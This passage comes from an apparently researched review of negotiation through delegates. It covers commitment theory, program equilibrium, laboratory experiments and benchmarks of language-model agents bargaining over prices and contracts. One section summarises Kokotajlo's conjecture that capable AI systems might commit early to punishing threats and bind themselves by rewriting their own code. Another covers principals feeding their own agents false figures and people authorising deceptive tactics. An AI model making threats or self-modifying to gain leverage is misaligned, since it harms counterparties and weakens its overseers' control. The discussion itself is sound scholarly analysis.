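Cai and Cont's full model also includes the delegate's effort, which the seller can't observe. In one numerical example, 39% of negotiations end without a deal and about 16% of the total surplus is lost. The seller still earns over 65% more than it would without using the contract strategically. Cai and Cont suggest that American car dealers do something similar when they base commissions on a car's invoice price. Manufacturers later refund part of that price, so the invoice is higher than the dealer's real cost. Salespeople who earn nothing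 below the invoice price won't sell below it, even when the dealer would profit. A mandate that serves its principal well can therefore produce a high impasse rate.

Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, considers bargaining in which both parties can choose negotiators whose tastes differ from their own. In his main case, both choose such negotiators unless the parties' own tastes are identical. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both end up worse off than if they had represented themselves.

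### How AI agents fit these conditions

The theorems above are about principals and delegates in general. Applying them to agents built on language models is conjecture, but each of the theorems' conditions has a fairly clear counterpart in such agents.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that system prompts, the standing instructions added to what a user types, are generally hidden. A buyer's agent sees only the seller's messages, and the seller's agent can write "I can't go below $9,700" without penalty, whether or not it is true. A software delegate also earns no wage and gains nothing by shirking. If it follows its mandate, it seems close to the case in which Katz found that secret contracts don't commit anyone.

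The other side may still know how the agent bargains, because many users rent the same few models and a buyer can test one before negotiating with it. Schelling also saw delegates as a way to bring in someone with different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. A seller could likewise pick an agent that is well known for walking away. But Hadfield and Koh cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences that users can steer. If a buyer might persuade an agent to abandon its instructions, even a published minimum price is doubtful.

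Prompts are also easy to change. A principal who gets an alert can replace $9,700 with $9,400 in seconds, which removes most of the delay that Bester and Sákovics relied on. If AI agents also make it easier to look for another van, their result on search suggests a further loss of bargaining power.

Some designs make it harder for a principal to change an agent's instructions. An agent that negotiates towards a midnight deadline and can't communicate with its principal resembles Schelling's messenger, who has travelled too far to receive new orders. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes delegation to programmed agents as a form of "behavioural commitment", because participants in experiments can't change course once the game has begun. Experimenters enforce that rule, but in a commercial negotiation each side needs another reason to believe the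 opposing principal won't step in. A firm that uses one agent in thousands of purchases has a reputational reason not to intervene, which somebody selling a single van lacks.

Showing the code would help only if the other side knew that this code was the code running. In the discussion under gwillen's post about the pizzeria, one commenter pointed out that for every program that matches its published code, there is another with the same published code that passes the same tests and then does something else. The commenter compared this to the worry about electronic voting machines.

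Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, are one way to make an offer binding. According to *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023), they remove the need for a notary to hold the money, but they also make it easier to extract money from others. In one of the paper's examples, a supplier and a customer each earn 10. The customer then commits to paying the supplier 2 whenever it produces little, unless the supplier pays the customer 3 up front. If the supplier refuses, producing little becomes its best choice whatever the customer does. The customer then buys little, and the supplier ends up with 6. The supplier therefore pays the 3 and keeps 7. Simulated learning agents didn't always reach the outcome this reasoning predicts.

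When the prompt is private and editable, as is common, a buyer has good reason to treat a stated floor of $9,700 as an opening position. But the seller's agent may be following that floor strictly while the seller is asleep. Because the buyer doesn't believe the floor is firm, it doesn't get the seller a better price, but it still blocks a sale at $9,500.

### Programs that read each other

If both sides could verify each other's code, a delegate could do more than announce a floor. It could make its behaviour depend on the other delegate's program. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program as text. For the van sale, both principals could submit this:

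```
if other_program == this_program:
    trade at $9,500
else:
    refuse every offer
```

If both sides submit the same program, the texts match and the van sells for $9,500. If the seller instead submits a program that rejects any price below $9,700, the buyer's program detects the difference and refuses to trade, so the seller gains nothing instead of $500. The same holds for the buyer, so neither has a reason to deviate.

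Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves if the other tried to minimize their payoff. In the van sale, that amount is zero, because either side can refuse to trade. Every price between $9,000 and $10,000 therefore qualifies, and so does no deal. This means readable code can make a wasteful arrangement as stable as an efficient one. Suppose the program above had an extra line that made the seller's copy refuse half the time. Each side would average only $250, but anyone who removed the line from their own copy would cause a mismatch and get nothing.

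The matching rule is also brittle, since two programs that would both trade at $9,500 reach an impasse if one programmer adds a comment to the code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that try to prove what the other program will do instead of comparing texts, so programs that are written differently can cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs can also reach a wide range of outcomes by simulating each other, but not all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

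Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, generalised the idea from programs to any device whose commitment depends on the other player's device. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers always fight, while flexible ones cooperate with each other but fight everyone else. Each spouse's best choice is therefore a flexible lawyer, a delegate who can give way, whatever the other spouse does.

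Such conditions can be circular. If two shops both promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each device respond to the other device but not to the other side's final action. They then prove a "commitment folk theorem" for two players who know each other's payoffs. A single set of devices can sustain every outcome that gives both players at least their guaranteed amount, including outcomes chosen by a joint lottery. In the lottery, each device submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides the result, so neither side can bias it. Each player can also choose to play the original game without a device.

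In Kalai and colleagues' construction, each device specifies a plan, and if the two plans differ, each device carries out its own fallback. In a sale, the harshest fallback is to refuse to trade. With that fallback, a seller's device set to $9,700 and a buyer's device set to $9,300 reach the same impasse as two hard bargainers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the devices need "substantial coordination" to do better than the fallback.

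These theorems assume that one program can read another and act on what it reads. A language model is much harder to read, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that even its developers can't fully interpret. A principal could put the price floor in a few lines of ordinary code outside the model. The other side could then check the floor, but not how the model will negotiate above it.

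### Committing before the other side can

Schelling pointed out that a commitment gives no leverage over a bargainer who can't receive messages. For the same reason, an AI agent that can read the other side's commitment may be better off not reading it.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AI systems could commit too soon. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents give in to credible threats, and make threats when they expect the other side to give in. Each therefore has an incentive to commit before learning what the others have committed to. An agent can do this even after the others have committed, as long as it hasn't yet considered them. Committing early leaves less time to think, and two agents may lock themselves into incompatible positions.

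In Kokotajlo's main example, two highly capable AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

These rules can give different prices even for a van. Suppose the seller would accept $9,000, and the buyer values the van at $10,000 but has only $9,600 in cash. The seller could gain at most $600 and the buyer at most $1,000. The Nash solution still gives each side $500, for a price of $9,500. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the seller $375 and the buyer $625, for a price of $9,375. If the seller is committed to the Nash solution and the buyer to Kalai–Smorodinsky, the van doesn't sell, even though each side asks only for what is fair under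 its own rule.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable systems that see this coming would commit early, because waiting to become wiser reduces their bargaining power. His answer to the objection that people seldom make devastating threats is that an AI system could bind itself by changing its own code, which humans can't do. He presents this as a conjecture and says he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

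A buyer can also resist early commitments without always refusing them. Suppose the buyer considers $500 each fair and meets a seller who is committed to getting $700. If the buyer accepts with a probability of 70%, the seller averages $490, which is less than the $500 available from a fair demand. A seller who knows about this policy has no reason to commit to $700. But sellers who committed without knowing about it, or who sincerely believe that $700 is fair, will still lose 30% of such sales.

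*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from April 2025, argued that an agent could escape the time pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, which left a narrower claim that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

### Misinforming one's own agent

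A principal can also commit by giving the agent false information. If the seller tells the agent that keeping the van is worth $9,700, a faithful agent will refuse an offer of $9,500.

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied learning algorithms that play the same game against each other many times on behalf of users. The agents minimise regret, which means that over time each does about as well as if it had always played the single action that was best in hindsight. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that users can often do better by giving their own agent a false report than a true one, because the other side's agent adapts to the behaviour that the false report produces.

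In one example, two firms decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs ½ to make. If both firms tell their agents their true cost, each agent learns to produce 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces 1/4, the other firm's agent cuts back to 1/8, and the misreporting firm earns 1/32. But the other firm has the same incentive to underreport. In equilibrium, both report a cost of 2/5, each agent produces 1/5, and each firm earns 1/50, which is 28% less than if both had been honest.

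Misreporting doesn't always hurt both sides. In another of their games, it leads to an outcome both users prefer. In games of pure opposition, such as variants of matching pennies, both users may misreport and get the same payoffs as if they had reported honestly.

The other side's agent in these examples never sees the false report but learns from repeated play, which substitutes for a visible mandate. The theorems therefore apply more naturally to two firms whose agents trade every day than to the sale of one van, and they concern regret-minimising algorithms, not language models.

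Hadfield and Koh suggest studying AI bargaining as a "preference selection game", in which people first choose their agents' goals and the agents then divide the surplus. Software designers can shape an agent's preferences much more freely than employers have ever been able to shape a human delegate's. They warn that this freedom could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys surplus, but they raise this as a possibility for economists to investigate and have not proved that it will happen.

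## What happened in laboratories when people bargained through delegates?

In theory, delegation can win a better price or lose the sale, depending on what the delegate is allowed to accept and what the other side knows about those limits. Economists and psychologists have tested delegation in the laboratory since the early 1990s, first with human delegates and later with software. Some found more failed deals, while others found more generous offers or more cooperation.

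### Human delegates and failed deals

People who bargain face to face in a laboratory usually capture nearly all of the surplus, yet real negotiations often break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, attributed the difference to delegates, who usually bargain for principals outside the laboratory. They replaced principals with delegates in an experiment and found a "substantial increase in inefficiency".

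Their abstract gives no failure rates, and it mentions an explanation for the increase without stating it. Inefficiency can include late deals and deals on wasteful terms as well as impasses. The abstract relates the result to "preference distortion games", in which players gain by acting on preferences other than their own, much as a principal may gain by misinforming a delegate.

*The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* (Bazerman, Neale and colleagues, 1992) compared property sales with no intermediary, with an agent and with a mediator. Using an agent raised both the selling price and the rate of impasse. Using a mediator didn't affect the price. The abstract doesn't give impasse rates, so the size of the increase is unclear.

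A commission could produce both effects even if nobody bargained harder. If the van's seller owes an agent 6% of the price, the seller needs a price of $9,574 to keep $9,000, so the bargaining zone shrinks from $1,000 to $426. At 10%, the seller needs $10,000 and the zone disappears. In a separate study, Bazerman and colleagues found that agents charged a lower percentage when the bargaining zone was smaller. Lower commissions would save some of the deals with small bargaining zones.

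Another possible cause is the choice of delegate. Hagmann and Feiler (2020), in *The Agent-Selection Dilemma in Distributive Bargaining*, found that principals chose overly aggressive delegates, so the delegates who bargained held more polarised views than the pool they came from. The principals ended up worse off than they would have been with randomly assigned delegates. Both sides could have done better by choosing less aggressive ones. If each side could have gained by doing this alone, the aggression was a mistake, unlike in the game between hard and soft van traders, where being hard is a reasonable gamble.

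People don't always choose aggressive delegates. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms each chose a contract for their manager. One contract rewarded profit alone, and the other added a bonus for sales. Owners rarely chose the sales bonus, although theory predicts they will. Their choice was sensible, because managers with different contracts didn't behave as the theory predicts. But these firms were choosing how much to sell rather than bargaining, so no deal could fail.

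### Delegates who make or receive a final offer

Several experiments use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so every rejection of a positive offer is a wasteful impasse. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports that proposers usually offer 40% to 50% of the sum and that responders usually reject offers of about 20%.

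*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) found that proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, because the proposer's offer in this game is final with or without a delegate.

One explanation is that a delegate takes some of the blame. De Melo and colleagues cite research on drug prices in which consumers reacted less angrily when a company raised a price through an intermediary than when it did so itself. A less angry responder may accept a smaller offer, in which case the proposer gets more money by using a delegate without causing more impasses.

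Responders who used delegates did worse. When the proposer couldn't observe the delegation, the responder's share fell, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. If proposers are wrong about that, the delegate rejects the offer and the two sides reach an impasse.

In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) found that offers were significantly higher when principals had to hire delegates from a competitive market to make them than when principals made the offers themselves. Choy and colleagues concluded that the responders' power to reject and the delegates' contracts could explain the conflict with earlier results. For example, a delegate who earns a fee only if the responder accepts has a reason to offer more than the principal would.

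### Choosing a cooperative lawyer

Delegates can also make it safer to cooperate. In *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, Croson and Mnookin (1997) modelled a lawsuit as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by fighting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither fights than if both do. Harvard law students each chose a "lawyer" to play ten rounds for them. The lawyers were fixed strategies rather than people, so they were more like software than the name suggests. One always cooperated, one always fought, and one followed a mixture of moves that the student set in advance.

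Two cooperative lawyers earned their clients $5 each over the ten rounds, and two fighters earned their clients $3 each. If a fighter met a cooperator, the fighter's client got $7 and the other client got $1. There was no impasse in this game, but mutual fighting wasted $4 of a possible $10.

In the basic version, 40 students each chose a lawyer without knowing what the other side had chosen. In the second, 46 students chose, and any student whose cooperative lawyer was matched with an uncooperative one could then switch lawyers.

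| | No chance to switch | Cooperative side can switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the cooperative lawyer | 17.5% | 76.1% |
| Chose the fighter | 42.5% | 13.0% |
| Chose a mixture | 40.0% | 10.9% |
| Cooperative moves | 39.0% | 80.4% |

The right to switch removes the reward for fighting. A student who picks the fighter against a cooperative lawyer can expect the other student to switch, which leaves both with $3 instead of $5. All nine students who got the chance to switch took it, six moving to the fighter and three to a mixture. So the students cooperated because it had become safe, not because they were willing to be exploited.

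The experiment tests a rule for choosing delegates. It doesn't compare delegation with bargaining in person, because both groups used delegates. If few people start with a cooperative lawyer, most of those who do will meet a combative one and switch, so the rule may lead to less cooperation than if they had to keep their first choice.

Croson and Mnookin assume that everyone knows each lawyer's reputation in advance, that switching lawyers is free, and that nobody can switch once the dispute begins. They call these assumptions demanding. Field data on arbitration are less encouraging. In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013) found that parties in New Jersey slowly moved to hiring lawyers almost universally, although this cost more than agreeing to do without them and didn't appear to change the outcomes.

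### Programming an agent to bargain

De Melo and colleagues ran four online experiments to see whether people instruct a software agent to act as they would themselves. The agents were simple and had almost no discretion. In the first three experiments, participants played for tickets in $30 lotteries in the ultimatum game and the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps the proposed share even if the responder rejects. The first two rows of the table average the two games.

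| | Directly | Through a programmed agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Accepted an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | 62% | 39% |
| Reached a deal with a tough negotiator | 44% | 23% |
| Final demand in that negotiation, out of 760 points | 307 | 484 |

In De Melo and colleagues' first experiment, the 197 participants were more generous when they programmed an agent to make the offer. In the second, the 198 participants were less willing to let an agent accept an unfair offer. The researchers interpret both results as a stronger concern for fairness. But more generous offers reduce the number of impasses, while more refusals increase it.

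The bottom two rows come from a longer negotiation with 96 participants. Each sold a consignment of mobile phones and bargained over the price, the warranty and the length of the financing contract. A computer script played the buyer, though participants thought they were bargaining with a person. Based on the experiment's payoff table, the script's offers rose from 30 points to 140 over six rounds. Participants who used an agent first taught it by accepting or countering example offers for each round. Those who bargained directly cut their demands by an average of 266 points between the first round and the last, while the agents' demands fell by 80.

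Participants who failed to reach a deal got no lottery tickets, so they lost out at every impasse. The drop in the agreement rate from 44% to 23% is the clearest measured effect of a software delegate on impasses in these experiments. However, the sample was small and the buyer's script made unusually low offers. The same instructions might have caused few impasses against a buyer who made reasonable offers.

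The third experiment showed that the effect on refusals didn't require software. De Melo and colleagues asked some of its 300 participants to decide in advance, without an agent, which offers they would accept. These participants accepted 46% of unfair offers, almost the same as the 45% for participants who programmed an agent. Participants who saw the offer before deciding accepted 60%. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people who consider every possible offer in advance rely more on general rules about fairness. Someone responding to an actual offer has to decide whether to turn down money.

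In the first experiment, people also offered less to an agent representing a person (6.3 tickets) than to a person directly (7.3). This drop is about as large as the increase in offers when people programmed their own agents. If the two effects simply add up, two programmed agents would offer each other about as much as two people would, but they would refuse low offers more often, leading to more impasses. This inference is rough because the refusal results cover only offers of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20, and a script always played the other side.

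In some of the earlier experiments that de Melo and colleagues review, people's programs behaved just as their owners did, and in others the programs were more demanding.

Experience may also change which tactics people want an agent to use. In *Welcome to the Real World*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch asked people which of 17 tactics they would authorise an agent to use, such as making an extreme opening demand or misrepresenting their goals. Participants then spent up to ten minutes dividing 20 items with a software agent and answered the same questions again. The agent was either tough or fair, and either polite or rude. After exclusions, 225 people remained.

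Participants who had faced a tough agent became more willing to authorise deceptive tactics, even though none of the agents had lied. The agent's manners made no significant difference. Participants only stated what they would authorise, and no agent then negotiated under those instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether more deals would have failed.

Its scores show that toughness needn't destroy much surplus. Tough agents averaged 36.6 points and their opponents 24.7, a total of 61.3. Fair agents averaged 32.1 and their opponents 30.1, a total of 62.2. The tough agents' gain came mostly from the other side's share. But they had no firm minimum. They opened by demanding nearly everything, gave ground when the other side persisted, and made a conciliatory offer if time was running out. A delegate with a mandate of $9,700 can open just as high but can't make a final concession below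 that figure.

### Letting an AI model decide

The agents in de Melo and colleagues' experiments only carried out decisions that people had already made. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave people access to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that could make the decisions itself. They put 243 people into 81 groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each player valued the colours differently and knew only their own values. In each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them, chosen at random, made the trade. Players received $10 plus a bonus that depended on their gains and averaged $4.50.

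Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help:

- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A delegate moved for the player, who couldn't veto the decision.

Players could decline the help on any turn, and the others couldn't tell whether a player had used it. When asked which kind of help they would want in a future game, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while the rest wanted none.

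Groups without AI, from an earlier experiment, had captured 54% of the largest possible surplus. Access to a delegate raised that by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the adviser and 2.6 for the coach. The evidence for the delegate's effect is only suggestive, because the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter". Players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to cautious trades. Time pressure may have contributed, since the model took over ten seconds to respond in a sixty-second turn.

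The delegates' advantage came from more valuable trades, not more frequent agreement. Of the 729 proposals in each condition, 44% led to a trade with the adviser, 51% with the coach and 48% with the delegate. Even the swaps that players proposed by hand created more value when delegates were available, with an average joint gain of 3.1, against 2.7 in the other two conditions.

This is the most favourable result for AI delegation among these experiments, but players couldn't instruct the delegate to hold out for a minimum gain. The delegate chose each move based on what the chips were worth to its principal. A rejected proposal also did little harm, because the game continued until the ninth turn.

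### What carries over to AI agents

The experiments differed in who could refuse a deal. Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers made offers through a delegate, and the responder made the final decision. When AI agents bargain for both sides, either can end the negotiation. The property sales and the phone negotiation are closer to that situation, and delegation made impasses more common in both.

A delegate's pay can also change which offers it accepts. Suppose the van's buyer offers $9,300. If the seller's delegate refuses, there is a 30% chance that the buyer comes back with $9,800 and a 70% chance that the buyer leaves. A delegate who earns a flat $50 for any sale accepts, because refusing would earn it only $15 on average. A delegate who earns 20% of anything above $9,200 refuses, because it would earn $20 by accepting and an average of $36 by refusing. The seller, after paying the bonus, would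 gain $280 if the delegate accepted and an average of $204 if it refused. The bonus therefore makes the delegate risk an impasse that the seller would rather avoid.

A flat fee can cause the opposite problem. If the chance of the higher offer were 50%, the seller would gain by waiting, but the flat-fee delegate would still accept. In *Bargaining with a partially-incentivized agent*, Ingersoll and Roomets (2020) tested several percentage-based pay schemes in the laboratory and found that the effect of raising the percentage didn't always go in the same direction.

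An AI agent earns no commission, so it has neither of these motives. If it is cheap to use, it also barely shrinks the bargaining zone. But the company that supplies the agent may charge a fee for each deal or a share of the savings, which would give the company a reason to build an agent that closes too readily or holds out too long.

Human delegates also have to satisfy the people who sent them. *Negotiation Processes As Sources of (And Solutions To) Interorganizational Conflict* (Lingo, Fisher and McGinn, 2012) reviews research in which delegates used threats and pressure to show their concern for absent constituents. A union negotiator who concedes quickly may look disloyal even if the deal is good. An AI agent has no job or standing to protect, so this reason for impasse should mostly disappear.

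Blame-shifting may not carry over well to AI agents either. In de Melo and colleagues' second experiment, people accepted unfair offers about equally often from humans (50%) and from agents acting for humans (52%), so the proposer's advantage that Fershtman and Gneezy found with human delegates didn't appear. But these agents had no discretion, and people might blame the principal less for an offer that the AI chose itself.

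The disadvantage of having an unseen delegate seems more likely to persist with AI agents. Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers offered less because they expected the responder's delegate to give in, and de Melo and colleagues' participants offered less to agents than to people. An AI agent's instructions are usually hidden, so a buyer who expects the agent to give in may offer less than the lowest price it can accept, and the sale fails.

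Reputation is harder to transfer to AI agents. Croson and Mnookin's cooperative lawyer always cooperated, and everyone knew it. Two people can give the same AI model opposite instructions, so knowing which model someone uses is little help in predicting whether it will be flexible. A supplier could offer an agent whose users can't turn off its willingness to compromise. Reproducing Croson and Mnookin's conditions would also require each side to see which agent the other had chosen and be free to change its own before the talks began.

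The effect of deciding in advance applies most directly to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on who or what the delegate is. A seller who writes "refuse anything below $9,500" has turned down $9,400 before anyone offers it, but might accept it in person with the buyer about to leave. An agent given only the seller's true reservation price, $9,000, can still decide whether to accept $9,400 when the offer comes.

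## How often do AI agents fail to agree with each other?

AI agents under ordinary instructions usually reach a deal when one is possible. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had agents built on nine language models negotiate a supply contract 9,840 times. In their main test, the same model bargained for both sides (self-play), and the agents agreed in 98.9% of 2,160 negotiations. They lost more of the surplus to poor terms and slow haggling than to impasses.

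### A supply contract with private information

In Liang and Xu's task, a seller makes goods for $30 a unit and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be around 80 units or around 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, with messages to support their offers, for up to ten rounds. If they don't agree by then, both earn nothing. Both agents know how quickly delay shrinks each side's gains, and both have instructions to refuse a contract that would lose money.

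A bargaining zone always exists, and it is wide. When demand is strong, the best order is 80 units. These cost the seller $2,400 to make and bring the buyer about $4,560 on average, a little less than 80 × $60 because some units may go unsold. The gap between those two amounts is 90% of the seller's cost, compared with 11% for the van.

Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The flagships agreed every time, the mid-tier models 99.9% of the time and the baselines 96.8%. Of the 24 impasses, 23 were between baseline models, and in all 24 the agents ran out of rounds. When flagships from different companies bargained with each other, all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement.

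The self-play agents captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. Of the 4.6 percentage points they missed, 2.9 came from poor contract terms, 1.1 from impasses and 0.6 from contracts that lost money for one side.

Delay could waste much more of the surplus than impasses do. Perfectly rational bargainers would settle this contract in 1.25 rounds on average, but the agents took 2.98. Liang and Xu report in their abstract that delay wastes 21–34% of the surplus, depending on how patient the two sides are. Their results table shows the total shortfall after discounting, which also includes the few points lost to impasses and poor terms. This shortfall is 25% when both sides are patient and 39% when the buyer is in a great hurry, with an average of 34%.

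The extra rounds arose partly because sellers who made the first offer tended to propose about 60 units, midway between the two possible levels of demand. In the rational benchmark, the seller opens with an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, so the reply reveals the buyer's level of demand. Stronger models took more rounds than weaker ones (3.25 versus 2.75) but found better contracts. Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max, captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting but only 50.8% after.

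Whether a real principal would suffer this loss depends on how long each round takes. Two AI agents exchange offers in seconds, so two more rounds hardly matter unless a person has to approve each offer. Liang and Xu call the discounted figures a stress test.

There were 138 losing contracts, in which at least one side accepted a loss, or nearly six for every impasse. In most of them, the buyer agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in. They occurred in 19.2% of the baseline models' negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the mid-tier models and none for the flagships. The worst model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, produced a losing contract 36.2% of the time.

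The split of the surplus depended on which company's model was bargaining. In self-play, buyers got 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Against the other companies' flagships, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. For each pair of companies, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the buyer's share by 7–18 percentage points.

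The patience that the prompts assigned to each side had a larger effect, but less than theory predicts. A very impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When the patience levels were reversed, the buyer's share was 71%, below the predicted 91%.

A principal can misstate this patience to its own agent. When delay reduced payoffs only modestly, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if their prompts exaggerated the loss. As sellers, all nine did best on average when their prompts gave the true figure.

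### Tasks with more failures

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models over second-hand goods and Amazon products. Every pairing of buyer and seller models, including each model with itself, bargained over the same 600 listings. For 400 of these, there was a price both sides could accept. The agents had ten rounds and could quit at any time. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) almost certainly describes the same work, since the university and both numbers match, but it names no models and gives no impasse figures.

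When a bargaining zone existed, the AI agents reached agreement in 86.4% to 98.0% of negotiations, depending on the model and its role. The average was about 94%, so roughly 600 of 10,000 worthwhile deals failed. Private information alone can produce a much higher failure rate. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer game, 44% of negotiations with a bargaining zone end in impasse. The comparison is loose because the AI agents could make several offers and faced a different spread of reservation prices.

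A high opening demand wasn't associated with more failures in this tournament. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller and closed 95.6% of its possible sales, the highest rate. Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded most slowly and had the lowest seller rate, 91.7%. Gemini-2.5-Flash as a buyer had the lowest rate in either role. It conceded quickly but also ended its negotiations earliest. With only five models, these are only associations.

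*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) tested five models on 111 tasks, from buying a used phone to acquiring a business for around $100,000. Each model negotiated against copies of itself, and some tasks had several buyers or sellers. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 made a deal in every task. The other two were small models with public weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B made a deal in 79.3% of tasks and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in 51.4%.

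All of these failures happened because the agents used up their 20 rounds. In more than 40% of them, the buyer's and seller's prices had come within five dollars of each other, but a deal counts in AgenticPay only when both sides name the same price. In one negotiation over a software subscription, two copies of Qwen3-14B reached $8,700 and $8,701 and needed another exchange to close the last dollar. Agents like these have found the bargaining zone but can't settle on a single price, which is a different problem from two sides holding out for incompatible shares.

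In Zhu, Cui and colleagues' *PieArena* (2026), thirteen models bargained with each other in cases from an MBA negotiation course: a job offer with seven issues, a simple price, and a licence with payments that depend on a later approval. They had only six rounds to reach a deal. Agreement rates ranged from 78.9% for ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5% for Grok-4.1-fast.

Some of the failures may be formatting errors rather than disagreements. At the end, each agent had to write out the agreed terms in a fixed format, and the researchers scored a negotiation as no deal if they couldn't verify that the two versions matched. Claude Opus 4.5 produced valid output only 68.3% of the time. When it failed, it had often added an explanation to otherwise correct terms.

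In *PieArena*, MBA students also bargained with GPT-5, reaching a deal in 92.1% of sessions over a property and 92.7% over a job. GPT-5 reached a deal with other models 96.1% of the time. The mix of cases was different, so the comparison is rough, but two AI agents don't appear to fail more often than a person and an AI agent. Liang and Xu cite experiments by Davis and Hyndman in which people with private information who bargained with each other also agreed at high rates and with little delay.

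*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against a fixed program whose hidden limits and habits the researchers knew. Each model played 1,800 negotiations of up to ten rounds, 1,200 of them with a bargaining zone. Where a zone existed, twelve of the models reached agreement between 95.1% and 99.9% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini did so 52.2% of the time. Where no zone existed, one model made one bad deal in 600 negotiations and the others made none.

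GPT-4o-mini signed losing contracts in over a third of Liang and Xu's negotiations. It must have agreed in at least 90% of them, because all the baseline models together had only 23 impasses. But in another task it turned down nearly half of the deals it should have made, so its agreement rate in one task would have been a poor guide to its rate in the other.

Zhang and colleagues also tested simple rules in place of AI. One rule moved each new offer just 1% of the remaining distance towards its limit, and it still reached agreement 92.2% of the time because the program on the other side gave way. If the van's seller and buyer both used this rule, opening at $11,000 and $8,000, ten concessions each would leave them far apart, at $10,809 and $8,191. A high agreement rate against a flexible counterpart is therefore weak evidence of how often two rigid sides would agree.

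### How to read an agreement rate

The same agreement rate can be too low in one study and too high in another. Suppose a model closes 90% of its negotiations. In Liang and Xu's task, every negotiation has a bargaining zone, so the model would miss one worthwhile contract in ten, about nine times the rate they measured. In TERMS-Bench, it would make 1,620 deals in 1,800 negotiations. Only 1,200 of the 1,800 have a bargaining zone, so at least 420 deals would leave at least one side worse off than with no deal.

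Real agreement rates can mislead in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 reached agreement in about 66% of all its TERMS-Bench negotiations, very close to the ideal of 67%. Qwen3-14B's rate in AgenticPay was higher, at 79%, but about a fifth of the possible deals failed. In the Yale tournament, about 63% of all 15,000 negotiations ended in agreement, against an ideal of 67%.

The table therefore gives rates only for negotiations in which a deal could have served both sides.

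| Study | Always a bargaining zone? | Could agents walk away? | Instructions or selection | Rounds | Payoff without a deal | Agreement rate with a zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and Xu (main test) | Yes | No, only keep refusing | Refuse losses | 10 | Zero | 96.8–100% by tier |
| Bergemann and colleagues | No, two-thirds | Yes | Refuse losses, open high, quit when appropriate | 10 | Zero | 86.4–98.0% by model and role |
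| Liu and colleagues (AgenticPay) | Yes | No | Seller wants to close a deal; buyer wants a good price | 20 | No gain, small scoring penalty | 51.4–100% by model |
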